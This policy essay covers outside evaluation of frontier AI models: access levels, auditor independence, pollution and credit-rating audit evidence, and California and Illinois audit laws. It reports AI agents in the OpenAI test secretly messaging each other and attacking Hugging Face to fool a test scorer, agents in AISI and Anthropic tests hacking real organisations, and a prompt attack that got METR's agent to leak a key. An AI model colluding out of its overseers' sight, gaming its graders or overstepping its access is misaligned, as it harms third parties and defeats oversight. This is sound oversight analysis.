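Outside evaluators usually have less access to a model than its developer does. The EU's code of practice for developers calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | When it might be enough |
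|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send requests and read the answers ("black-box") | Minimal | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2 | See some internal data, such as the probability of each word ("grey-box") | Substantial | A large improvement in capabilities |
| AL3 | See all the internal workings and retrain the model ("white-box") | Comprehensive | A step change, or a release that depends on the result |

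The time evaluators are given also matters, because with more of it they can fix faulty tests, repeat those with surprising results and design new ones for the specific model. AISI and Apollo Research each had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, while the longest evaluations last more than 20 working days.

Charnock and colleagues based their levels on company reports, existing standards, earlier research and discussions with experts. They did not measure how much each level improves a test. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured this for three kinds of audit in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* They trained small neural networks to act as auditors, then varied how much of the model each auditor could see, how many of the model's answers it had, and how large it was, using size as a proxy for computing power.

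In one experiment, researchers trained 1,650 small models and had auditors estimate how differently the models treated two groups of people. Giving the auditors more of a model's answers usually reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, on a scale where the gap between the groups can be at most 1. Using a larger auditor reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10. Letting the auditor see inside the model reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03, because this kind of unfairness shows up in the answers.

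Access mattered far more when a dishonest developer replaced a model's real answer with its answer to a different question. Goyal and colleagues scored detection from 0.5 (no better than guessing) to 1 (perfect). Auditors who saw only the final answer scored about 0.5, however much data or computing power they had. Seeing the model's raw score and internal layers (the stages of its calculation) raised the average to roughly 0.7.

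The third experiment tested whether auditors could tell when four large language models were lying. Seeing the internal layer closest to the output raised the score by 0.13 on average, while each further layer added 0.01 or less. Auditors scored 0.92 with that one layer and 100 examples, compared with 0.90 with 3,000 examples and no internal access. They scored 0.98 with both the layer and 3,000 examples.

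A developer could therefore share one layer and keep the rest of its model secret, and the auditor would lose little. But scores were high only for the kind of lie the auditors had trained on. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on new kinds of lie, and for one kind it was close to chance. A contractor that reports 99 percent accuracy on its own examples may do much worse on a model that lies in an unfamiliar way.

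These experiments show that an agency should decide what it wants to find out before it negotiates over access, because more data can sometimes make up for less access, but not when the developer might be cheating. The results can't be used to estimate how much access a pathogen test needs, since none of the experiments measured a dangerous capability and two used tiny models with five inputs.

### Protecting both sides' secrets

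Developers have good reasons to limit access. Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator who sees the probability of each word may be able to work out a model's size and design. An evaluator who works for several developers could unintentionally carry ideas from one to another. A model without safeguards could also help a dishonest evaluator carry out a cyberattack.

Other industries handle similar risks with temporary accounts, records of what each visitor opened, and secure rooms on the company's premises. An evaluator can also study parts of a model through a controlled connection without receiving a copy of its weights. These precautions take the developer's staff time, so the contract should specify who pays for them.

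Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret, because a developer that sees them can train its next model to answer them well or to hide its capabilities. Running a test on the developer's computers may reveal the questions. The AI Office's private tests could lose their value this way, so the access agreement should forbid the developer from storing or studying the questions. The evaluator should also hold some questions back for later models.

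A careless evaluator can put the developer at risk too. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, reported that an attacker had got one of its AI agents to reveal a key to a developer's service. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 of free credit that the developer had given METR. METR missed the theft partly because its own tests are so large that heavy use and strange error messages seemed normal. The attacker used the credit only on public models, but could have done far more harm with a key to an unreleased model without safeguards.

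### What METR's investigation of OpenAI cost

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with a set of tasks called ExploitGym. The AI agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked in order to fool it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the most detailed outside account of how the agents carried this out.

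Three researchers, two from METR and one from the non-profit Redwood Research, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. METR did not accept payment, but OpenAI gave it free use of its models, which METR valued at about $400,000. The AI Office's six lots average about €1.5 million each, or about €500,000 a year over three years, so one investigation like this at full price would use most of a lot's budget for a year.

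The bill was so high because there was far too much material for three people to read. The agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and the researchers had about 1,300 records of agents' work, many of them millions of words long. The researchers used GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading, although about 5 percent of the agents in the attack had run on the same model. It made mistakes and once overlooked a large part of the data. In The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, called the AI analysis "very credulous" because the rogue agents' reasoning often swayed it. METR found no case in which the model lied, but could not rule it out.

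An investigator with its own budget could have used another company's model to check the analysis, but OpenAI would still have had to let the records leave its systems or let a rival's model in. OpenAI also controlled how fast METR could work, and raised METR's limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute after METR asked.

OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions. These did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, or whether its planned fixes would help. OpenAI chose the period covered, 26 June to 13 July, although agents had used unauthorised message boards since May and continued to break into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. METR could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI had shut down and encrypted. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR was free to describe the terms of the work.

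METR had called for more in a proposal published the day before the agreement. It said investigators should be able to run the models involved and examine their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

OpenAI gave METR more access than it had first promised. It planned a two-day visit and initially supplied about 285 records that it had selected. When METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited the researchers back twice and used a simple search to find nearly 1,200 records, some of which METR already had. METR estimates that the agents in the final set wrote well over 95 percent of the relevant messages. Investigators might have learned less in six days if OpenAI had opposed their work.

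But this kind of help depends on goodwill. METR acknowledged that it had worried about discouraging other developers from inviting investigators, and that this worry affected some drafting and editing decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. No law filled the gap either. Goyal and colleagues report that the attack did not trigger California's reporting rules, which cover a narrow set of critical incidents. A government could still hire METR to investigate the next attack, but it should set the questions and dates itself and have the legal power to demand the records.

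### When the test causes the harm

Evaluators often test a model without its safeguards. They may also connect it to the internet, because a model that cannot look things up or download tools may appear less capable than it is. Both steps make the test more realistic and more dangerous.

In late July 2026, AISI set hacking challenges for AI agents that had internet access and some safeguards switched off. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The attempts failed and AISI knew of no real harm, according to the technical report quoted by Willison (2026).

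AISI noticed unusual data leaving its systems and stopped the tests. Out-Law reports that AISI had not explicitly told the agents what they must not do online. Clear instructions might have helped, but an evaluator should not rely on a model to obey them. The evaluator can also block every address the test does not need and have someone watch the agents' actions as they happen. AISI is a public body with its own expert testers, so the incident shows that moving tests into government does not make them safe.

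Contractors can add another source of error, because two organisations may each assume the other has taken a precaution. Anthropic used test environments built by the company Irregular. Claude's instructions said it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the companies had left the connection open. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude broke into the systems of real organisations. One fictional target shared its name with a real company's website, and Claude got into that company's database.

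Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, which involved only six of the runs. It found a fourth in August, while gathering records for METR to review. Its original search had missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Both companies had missed the first three incidents for up to three months, and the two victims that Anthropic could reach had not noticed them either.

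### Who is liable when a contractor runs the test?

Anthropic said it would approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible. That is a sensible way to prevent another accident, but it does not settle who would have to compensate the victims, and the law is unclear. A victim might sue the developer that supplied the model and wrote its instructions, the contractor that left the connection open, or an agency that ordered the test. Criminal laws against hacking usually depend on intent, so they are poorly suited to these accidents.

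A contract can determine which of these parties reimburses the others, but it cannot take away the victim's right to sue. Hiring a contractor may also change whom the victim can sue. In the United States, the Federal Tort Claims Act lets people claim against the federal government for its employees' negligence but generally not for its contractors'. The victim of a contractor's test might therefore have to claim against a small firm that cannot pay.

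This also weakens the firm's reasons to be careful. Suppose a firm with £2 million in assets runs a test that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing £100 million of damage. The expected damage is £100,000, so it would be worth spending £50,000 on precautions that removed the risk. But the firm can lose only its £2 million, so its own expected loss is only £2,000. It would save £48,000 on average by skipping the precautions.

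Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that governments could take on liability for outside evaluators for the next few years. They worry that uncertainty about liability keeps new firms out or pushes them into exploitative contracts. Government cover would also make sure victims got paid, but it could make the firms even less careful. An agency could limit this problem by covering only firms that let it inspect their test environments and making them pay the first part of any claim.

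Each party should otherwise be liable for what it controls: the contractor for the network it sets up, the developer for what it tells the contractor about the model, and the agency for any risk it insists on, such as a live internet connection. The contract should also name one person to check that connection before each test, and it should set a deadline for warning victims of a break-in. Anthropic identified its first three incidents on a Friday and told Irregular and the affected organisations the following Monday, about three months after the earliest break-in.

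## Can an evaluator be independent of the company that pays it?

A developer that hires its own evaluator chooses who does the work, pays for it and decides what the evaluator may see. The developer can reward a lenient report by hiring the evaluator again. It doesn't have to ask for leniency, because an evaluator that wants more work can guess which findings the developer would dislike.

Suppose an evaluator earns £300,000 a year in profit from one developer. It expects a 90 percent chance of keeping the work after a mild report, but only 60 percent after a harsh one. A harsh report therefore costs it £90,000 of next year's profit on average. If a regulator re-checks one report in five and always spots a false one, the penalty for a false report must exceed £450,000 to make honesty more profitable than leniency. If somebody other than the developer chooses the evaluator, a harsh report costs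 it nothing and a far smaller penalty is enough.

Refusing payment makes an evaluator only partly independent. METR took no fee for investigating OpenAI's agents, but it still needed OpenAI's permission to read the records and worried about discouraging future invitations.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on whether these powers distort reports comes from factories in India. In 1996 the state of Gujarat began requiring its more polluting plants to hire an auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested whether private audit firms would report more honestly if the plants no longer chose or paid them.

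The existing system had rules against abuse. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, a firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could ban auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid about $480 on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost around $800. At that price, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

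The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers picked about half of them at random for a new system, which ran for two years. They randomly assigned each of these plants an auditor that it had to use. A central fund paid the auditor a flat $900, enough to do the work properly and make a small profit. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

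Near the end, the engineers also re-checked plants under the old system. Auditors had reported 93 percent of those plants as within the limit for airborne particles, but the engineers found 59 percent above it. In the table, "just below the limit" means between 75 and 100 percent of it.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particle readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Engineers' particle readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
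| False reports of compliance, all pollutants | 29% | 5% |

In Gujarat, some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants where they had less to gain from leniency. The improvement therefore came from the changed incentives rather than from better auditors. This finding matters because some psychologists have argued that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests, however honest they mean to be.

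Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants under the old system. For one common measure of organic waste in water, that would be a drop of about 43 milligrams per litre, compared with a legal limit of 30. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the gap, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

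Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the dirtiest plants made the biggest cuts. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues' explanation is that the regulator saves its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for plants far above the limit, so these plants had the most to fear from an honest report.

We cannot tell from the experiment which change mattered most, because the researchers introduced the changes together and had too few plants to test each one alone. Some would probably have failed alone. Paying auditors from a central fund does little if plants can still choose a friendly one, and assigning auditors at random doesn't help much if the fee is too low to cover the measurements. There is one clue that the accuracy bonus mattered. When it began, the pollution that auditors reported under the new system jumped by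 about 0.26 standard deviations, with no similar jump under the old one. But the researchers did not assign the bonus at random, so something else that changed at the same time may explain the jump.

Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other industries, and some AI evaluations are harder to check than pollution readings. Pollution has agreed units, and a second engineer can repeat a reading ten days later. A regulator could re-check a fixed set of AI tests in much the same way, but it could not easily re-check an open-ended search for dangers. Gujarat's regulator also had a record of acting on bad results. In the year before the experiment, about a tenth of the plants had their electricity or water cut off at least once.

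### Credit ratings, aircraft and cloud software

Before the 2008 financial crisis, bond sellers chose and paid the agencies that rated their bonds. The US commission that investigated the crisis found that Moody's later downgraded 83 percent of the mortgage securities to which it had given its top rating in 2006. The downgrades alone do not prove bias, because many people who did not sell ratings also misjudged the housing market.

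Comparing raters with different incentives provides stronger evidence. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia of two agencies that rated the same companies. One agency was paid by the companies it rated, and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake.

In 2008 New York's attorney general got the credit rating agencies to charge for their ratings up front. A bond seller could no longer refuse to pay for a rating it disliked, but it could still take its next bond to another agency. Similarly, Illinois's rule that an AI auditor's fee cannot depend on its findings still lets a company that dislikes the findings hire a different auditor next time.

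The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some of Boeing's own engineers do certification work on the agency's behalf. In a survey Boeing carried out in 2016, 39 percent of the staff doing this work who replied said they had perceived potential undue pressure. A congressional committee published the results after two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. An employee depends on the company for a whole salary and a career, while an outside firm may have other clients. In 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve the individuals who do this work. AI evaluators who work inside a developer's offices should likewise answer to somebody outside the company.

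Cloud companies hire and pay the firms that assess their security for FedRAMP, the US government's approval programme for cloud services. ProPublica reports that FedRAMP tried to work around this conflict of interest by encouraging the firms to tell it in confidence about problems they were unwilling to put in their official reports. According to a former reviewer, Coalfire and Kratos did so in 2020 over GCC High, a set of Microsoft office programs for sensitive government data. Both firms said it was difficult or impossible to get enough information from Microsoft, yet both recommended the product. Kratos denies that it would approve a product it could not fully vet, and Microsoft says it cooperated.

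FedRAMP's own staff then spent 480 hours on the review without getting the diagrams they wanted. They approved GCC High in December 2024 anyway, with a warning about unknown risks, largely because so many agencies were already using it that refusing would have been too disruptive. The assessors had privately warned FedRAMP more than four years earlier. An independent evaluator is of little use when the regulator can't realistically refuse approval.

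John Bergin, who represented Microsoft in the talks, argued that FedRAMP should accept the assessors' answers because it had approved the assessors. Developers could make the same argument about licensed AI evaluators. A regulator that has vouched for a firm will find it more awkward to reject the firm's poor work. Still, FedRAMP put Kratos on a corrective plan under which the firm could have lost its accreditation.

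FedRAMP now has roughly two dozen employees and a $10 million budget, its lowest in a decade, while agencies are rushing to buy AI tools. ProPublica argues in a later article on the lessons for AI that this has made the paid assessors even more important.

### What AI evaluators say about pressure

AI evaluators have begun to describe similar pressure. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers so that they will keep working with them. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reported the remark.

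Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of the California Assembly who wrote one of the state's new audit laws, has heard the same in private. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, she recalls evaluators saying they have to be careful because they want developers "to let us back in". Her account is second-hand, and neither remark shows that anyone changed a finding. But evaluators gain nothing by admitting to this pressure, so their admissions are easier to believe.

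More than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September 2026 calling for standards for independent evaluation. They want evaluators to have full editorial control and to disclose their conflicts of interest. They also want developers to admit several evaluation groups, each with the same access as the developer's own safety staff. A developer would then gain less by shutting out the harshest group, because the others might find the same problems.

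Developers still restrict what evaluators can publish. In October 2026 OpenAI said it had run a pilot in which researchers from METR and Redwood Research worked inside the company to assess its safety systems. METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could share, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

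Evaluators also depend on the developer's staff, who know which records exist and which look strange. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face.

OpenAI says the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the company denies the dismissals were related to "safety concerns or speaking out". The Wall Street Journal reports that OpenAI was investigating a leak about the design of its models. According to Balesni, its investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher METR had hired to help with its investigation. They found that some of the three had exchanged disappearing messages with him on Signal,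 an app OpenAI had not approved for this purpose. OpenAI says this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

All three researchers deny sharing confidential information with outsiders, and Greenblatt denies leaking any. Korbak says OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post that appears in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni says OpenAI had authorised him to talk to Greenblatt. Wang says the company accused her of repeatedly opening an executive's email. She says she had asked OpenAI nearly a year earlier to remove her access, and that she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the access itself was not the problem.

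OpenAI has not said publicly what information the researchers allegedly mishandled, so outsiders cannot tell whose account is right. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties. He has an interest in saying so, but the fear would be reasonable even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals. Employees who do not know which conversations could get them fired will tell an evaluator less.

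Korbak wants developers to write clear rules for how staff may deal with auditors. Anthropic took a step in this direction in October, when it agreed to give METR staff "employee-like access" to its offices and internal systems. Its employees should share information with METR except in certain categories, including the design of its models, which Anthropic says is especially likely to leak. The three OpenAI researchers had been warning that new designs could make it harder for people to follow a model's reasoning, and an evaluator who may not ask about the design could miss that danger.

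### Private regulators with public licences

Some reformers would leave the checking to private firms and concentrate on controlling those firms. Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, call their version of this idea a regulatory market. The government sets the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for driverless cars. It then licenses private regulators, and every company in the industry must hire one. These regulators decide how to achieve the outcomes and compete for clients by finding cheaper or better ways to do it.

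Supporters argue that governments write rules too slowly for AI and cannot pay enough to hire the necessary experts. A private regulator can pay market salaries and has a reason to invent better tests. But it can also win clients by being lenient. To address this, Hadfield and Clark propose that the government monitor the results and take away the licences of regulators whose clients fall short.

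That answer works better for frequent accidents than for rare catastrophes. Suppose a careless regulator's clients have a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and a careful regulator's clients have a 0.1 percent chance. After ten years, the careless regulator still has about a 90 percent chance of a clean record, compared with 99 percent for the careful one. The government would learn almost nothing from these records until a catastrophe happened. It could learn more from near misses, but only if companies report them honestly. Otherwise it has to inspect the private regulators' work, which requires some of the expertise that the scheme was meant to let it do without.

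Bova, Di Stefano and Han, who modelled regulatory markets in *Both Eyes Open* (2023), warn against governments paying private regulators only for the unsafe behaviour they catch. Companies would adjust their behaviour to how hard the regulators look, so regulators would have less reason to improve their methods. Bova and his colleagues recommend paying regulators by default and withholding the money when they miss something they should have found.

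### What Illinois and California have enacted

Illinois has made audits compulsory but has not specified in much detail who may do them. California passed two laws in September 2026 on who may audit AI systems, but neither requires a developer to have an audit. The state's advisers proposed going much further in November.

| | Illinois | California AB 1405 | California SB 813 | California's November proposals |
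|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Law; audits begin in January 2028 | Law; compulsory registration from January 2029 | Law; state must publish criteria by May 2027 | Recommendations only |
| Must developers have their work checked? | Yes, every year | No | No | Yes, throughout development and use |
| Who may do it? | An independent third party | Registered auditors | Auditors approved as IVOs | Licensed IVOs |
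| Who picks the evaluator? | The developer | The developer | The developer | Possibly the state |

AB 1405 has the more detailed rules on independence. According to Mondaq, auditors may not review their own earlier work or take on an audit if a financial or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. The audit fee itself presumably doesn't count as such an interest, since that would rule out all paid audits. Auditors must also keep their records for at least ten years, and the state can deregister those who break the rules.

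Anyone who had significant responsibility at the developer for the matter under audit must wait 12 months before working on the audit. An auditor who hopes to work for a developer later may also hesitate to offend it. The law covers only audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law, so it might not cover a test of whether a model could help someone make a pathogen.

SB 813 lets auditors apply to become IVOs if they can show expertise in assessing AI risks. An early draft of the bill would have had IVOs check whether a system went beyond the legal minimum, and a California State Assembly analysis calls IVOs in that role "super-auditors". IVOs must report every year on their methods and on any funding that bears on their independence.

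The law gives developers a reason to volunteer for audits. If someone sues a developer over harm from its model, its having been audited under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This also makes a favourable report more valuable to the developer, which still chooses the auditor. Courts should therefore ask who chose the auditor and what it was allowed to see before giving its report much weight.

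### What California's advisers proposed

Nine days after signing these laws, Governor Gavin Newsom moved up some of their deadlines and convened four experts, including Hadfield, to recommend further changes. State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cites cases of AI agents working together to defeat security measures. The system described in the November report resembles a regulatory market. The state would set baseline standards, and developers would have to undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment, according to Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

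UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that licensed IVOs would turn the standards into test procedures and give the state their unredacted findings. Developers could not delete anything from the state's copy, which would remove one reason for a back channel like FedRAMP's. An IVO might still leave awkward findings out of its report if it feared losing the developer's business.

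If IVOs design the tests, it matters more who chooses the IVO. A developer could pick the one with the least demanding procedures and still comply. The report suggests that the state consider assigning evaluators itself, and that it revoke the licences of those that lack independence or expertise. According to CalMatters, the report also suggests extending whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, which could benefit evaluators who work inside a developer as contractors.

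None of this is law. California's legislature was due to return on 7 December 2026, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work with it on incident reporting and emergency shutdowns. He did not mention the assignment of evaluators in his statement.

### Which remedy removes which power?

Most remedies take away one of the developer's powers and leave the others.

| Remedy | What it stops | What it leaves |
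|---|---|---|
| Pooled funding | The developer withholding or reducing the fee | The developer can still choose a lenient evaluator |
| Assignment by the state | The developer choosing or dismissing its evaluator | The developer can still limit access |
| Rotation | The developer keeping a friendly evaluator for years | A lenient evaluator can still attract the next client |
| Disclosure | The two sides hiding fees, limits and deletions | Somebody has to act on what they disclose |
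| Re-checks | The evaluator filing a false report in safety | Open-ended searches are hard to repeat |
| A legal right of access | The developer shutting the evaluator out | Staff may still hold back what they know |

Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told Jefferson Public Radio that companies and governments should pay into a common fund for evaluators, and Anthropic has endorsed the idea. But if developers can still choose which evaluators receive the money, an evaluator has nearly as much reason to please them as before. Evaluators paid from a common fund should therefore be assigned to developers, not chosen by them.

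Gujarat's old system had both rotation and licensing, but 29 percent of readings were still false reports of compliance. A firm that had to leave one plant after three years could use its reputation for leniency to win another, and the threat of losing its certificate meant little when nobody repeated the measurements. California could make the same mistake if it relied on revocable licences and let developers choose their evaluators.

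Having the state assign evaluators and re-checking their results deserve priority, because these measures reduce both the reward for leniency and the chance that it goes undetected. The state could decide which evaluators are competent to do a test, then choose among them at random. Random assignment would remove some of the competition that Hadfield and Clark want, since developers could no longer reward a better evaluator with more work. The state could instead reward better evaluators by giving more assignments to those whose results hold up when someone repeats their tests.

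Re-checks would require the developer to keep a usable copy of the exact model the evaluator tested. Where a search is too open-ended to repeat, the state could test the evaluator by planting a flaw for it to find. Anthropic tried something similar in 2025, when it trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. The three teams that could study the model's weights and training data succeeded, and the team that could only send it requests failed. If an evaluator misses a planted flaw, the reason may therefore be its limited access to the model rather than the quality of its staff.

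An evaluator that the state assigns will depend on the state, which may not want bad news either. The US Justice Department began using GCC High before FedRAMP had finished reviewing it, and the department's chief information officer then pressed FedRAMP to approve it. A government that uses a developer's models or taxes its profits could be tempted to press evaluators in the same way. The office that assigns evaluators should therefore be separate from the agencies that buy AI, and it should publish the evaluators' findings with as few deletions as security allows.

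### What independence costs

Honest audits cost more. Gujarat's new system paid auditors nearly twice what plants had been paying, not counting the cost of re-checks. A large AI developer could easily afford this, but auditors are harder to find. An early version of California's 2025 AI safety law would have required annual audits, but the final law left them out. According to the California State Assembly analysis of the early version, the requirement would have started later to give a "nascent industry" of auditors time to grow.

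A shortage of evaluators also weakens the threat to revoke an evaluator's licence. Suppose a state has five developers to audit and three qualified evaluators, each able to do two full audits a year. Together they can do six audits, enough to cover every developer. If the state bans one evaluator, the other two can do only four, and one developer goes unaudited. Evaluators would know this, so they might not take the threat seriously. Strict rules against conflicts of interest make the shortage worse, because many of the people who understand advanced models have recently worked for the companies that build them.

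Random assignment can also give the evaluation of a biological risk to a firm that mainly understands hacking. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, warns in its guidelines that a proper evaluation may need experts in fields as different as cybersecurity, privacy and mental health. No small firm will have experts in all of these fields, so the state may have to assign teams from several organisations.

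Matt O'Shaughnessy, who worked on the guidelines, says that organisations tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only to satisfy the law. Their staff may also be less willing to make deeper changes that an assessor recommends. Bauer-Kahan, however, thinks strong legal requirements can prevent companies from testing only to reassure the public.

Vague requirements also cause problems. Bergin blamed the long dispute over GCC High partly on the lack of any standard for the diagrams FedRAMP wanted, although reviewers said that Amazon and Google routinely supplied them. A law can reduce both problems by requiring every developer to pass a short list of set tests and reserving part of each evaluation for whatever the evaluator thinks is worth investigating.

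There may be little time to build up the profession. Wiblin argues in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that new rules have to be in place within nine months, because AI systems could be doing nearly all the work of developing their successors as early as summer 2027. California does not have to publish its criteria for IVOs until May 2027. If it cannot find enough evaluators by then, it could assign and re-check only the tests for catastrophic risks, and let developers choose the evaluators for the other tests.

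## What can regulation, competition policy and public provision do about dominant providers?

A state with only a few qualified evaluators cannot easily threaten to drop a bad one. Governments that buy computing or AI models face the same difficulty when only a few companies sell them, because even a well-written contract is of limited use if the buyer has no other supplier. Laws can make it easier to leave a dominant company or limit what it may do, and governments can build an alternative. The best choice depends partly on whether the market could support more companies.

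### Is any part of AI a natural monopoly?

A market is a natural monopoly if one firm can supply it more cheaply than two. In symbols, this means C(Q) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂), where C(Q) is the cost of producing quantity Q and Q₁ + Q₂ = Q.

Legal scholars Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) argue in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* that AI is highly concentrated beneath its many competing apps. At the time, Nvidia had an estimated 80 to 95 percent of the market for AI graphics chips. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, made the chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, made the machines needed to produce the smallest ones. Amazon, Google and Microsoft dominated cloud computing.

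Narechania argues that AI models have features of a natural monopoly. Training a model is expensive but answering one more question is cheap, so the average cost per answer falls as a company gains users. Those users also supply data that can improve the model, which can attract more users.

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, reply that followers catch up too quickly for this to happen. OpenAI spent more than $100 million training GPT-4, the best model of 2023. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a better one that cost just over $5 million to train. Critics objected that this figure left out DeepSeek's earlier research, but OpenAI's figure left out research too. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate that the cost of training a model to a given standard halves every eight months. They also doubt that user data matters much now, because developers improve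 models mainly by training them on problems with checkable answers.

The paper's numbers support a weaker claim than its title. In one example, a developer spends $1 billion on training and $5 billion on running the model. Two developers sharing the same customers would spend $7 billion in total, so one would be cheaper, as in a natural monopoly. But duplicating the training adds only a sixth to the cost, which may be worth paying for competition and new ideas.

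A developer must also pay for research, as well as training, before it serves anyone. Tom's Hardware reported that most of Anthropic's computing goes to research and development. If research and training together cost $6 billion in the example, two developers would spend a total of $17 billion, 55 percent more than the $11 billion one would spend. That would make it much harder for the market to support many leading developers.

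The market has so far supported several providers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make the strongest models in late 2026, and the best freely available ones are some months behind. When the Pentagon removed Claude, it had other developers to turn to. A six-month-old model is good enough for most government work. It may not be good enough for an agency defending computer networks against attackers who have the newest model, which would leave that agency with only about three suppliers.

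Britain's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), found in its *Cloud services market investigation* (2025) that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30 to 40 percent of sales of basic cloud infrastructure in 2024, while Google had 5 to 10 percent. Large providers had lower average costs, but Amazon and Microsoft had also earned returns well above their cost of capital for years. Such profits would normally attract rivals, but the CMA found that rivals had to invest heavily in data centres before they could compete, and that fewer than 1 percent of customers changed provider each year. These barriers can protect a dominant company even where the market has room for others.

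Market shares for all cloud services are a poor guide to AI computing. Google had only 14 percent of the world cloud market in early 2026, behind Amazon with 28 percent and Microsoft with 21 percent, according to CNA's *Amazon, Microsoft cloud units to fall under new onerous Big Tech gatekeeper*. Yet Google holds about a quarter of the world's AI computing power. SpaceX, a newcomer to the business, rents out hundreds of thousands of chips.

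| | Concentration | What keeps rivals out |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | One leading designer, and one maker of the most advanced production machines | Years of engineering, and software written for Nvidia's chips |
| Cloud capacity | A few very large companies, with newer rivals in AI computing | The cost of data centres, and customers who cannot easily leave |
| Models | Three leaders, with many followers some months behind | The cost of research and computing |

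The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because a government could reasonably regulate cloud providers without setting chatbot prices. Goldstein and Salib would leave the model market alone for now, but they take no position on chips or cloud computing. Narechania and Sitaraman want rules in place before dominant companies gain more power, because antitrust cases can take years. They add that freely available models do not solve the problem of dominance in chips and cloud computing, since those models need the same chips and often run on the same clouds.

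### A legal right to change cloud provider

The EU's Data Act has given cloud customers the right to switch providers since September 2025. A provider may require no more than two months' notice, according to DLA Piper (2025). Under the text reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter VI*, it then normally has 30 days to complete the move, during which it must help the customer and keep the service running. Deloitte Legal notes that the 30 days can be extended to seven months in exceptional cases. An agency should therefore plan for a move to take three to nine months, including notice.

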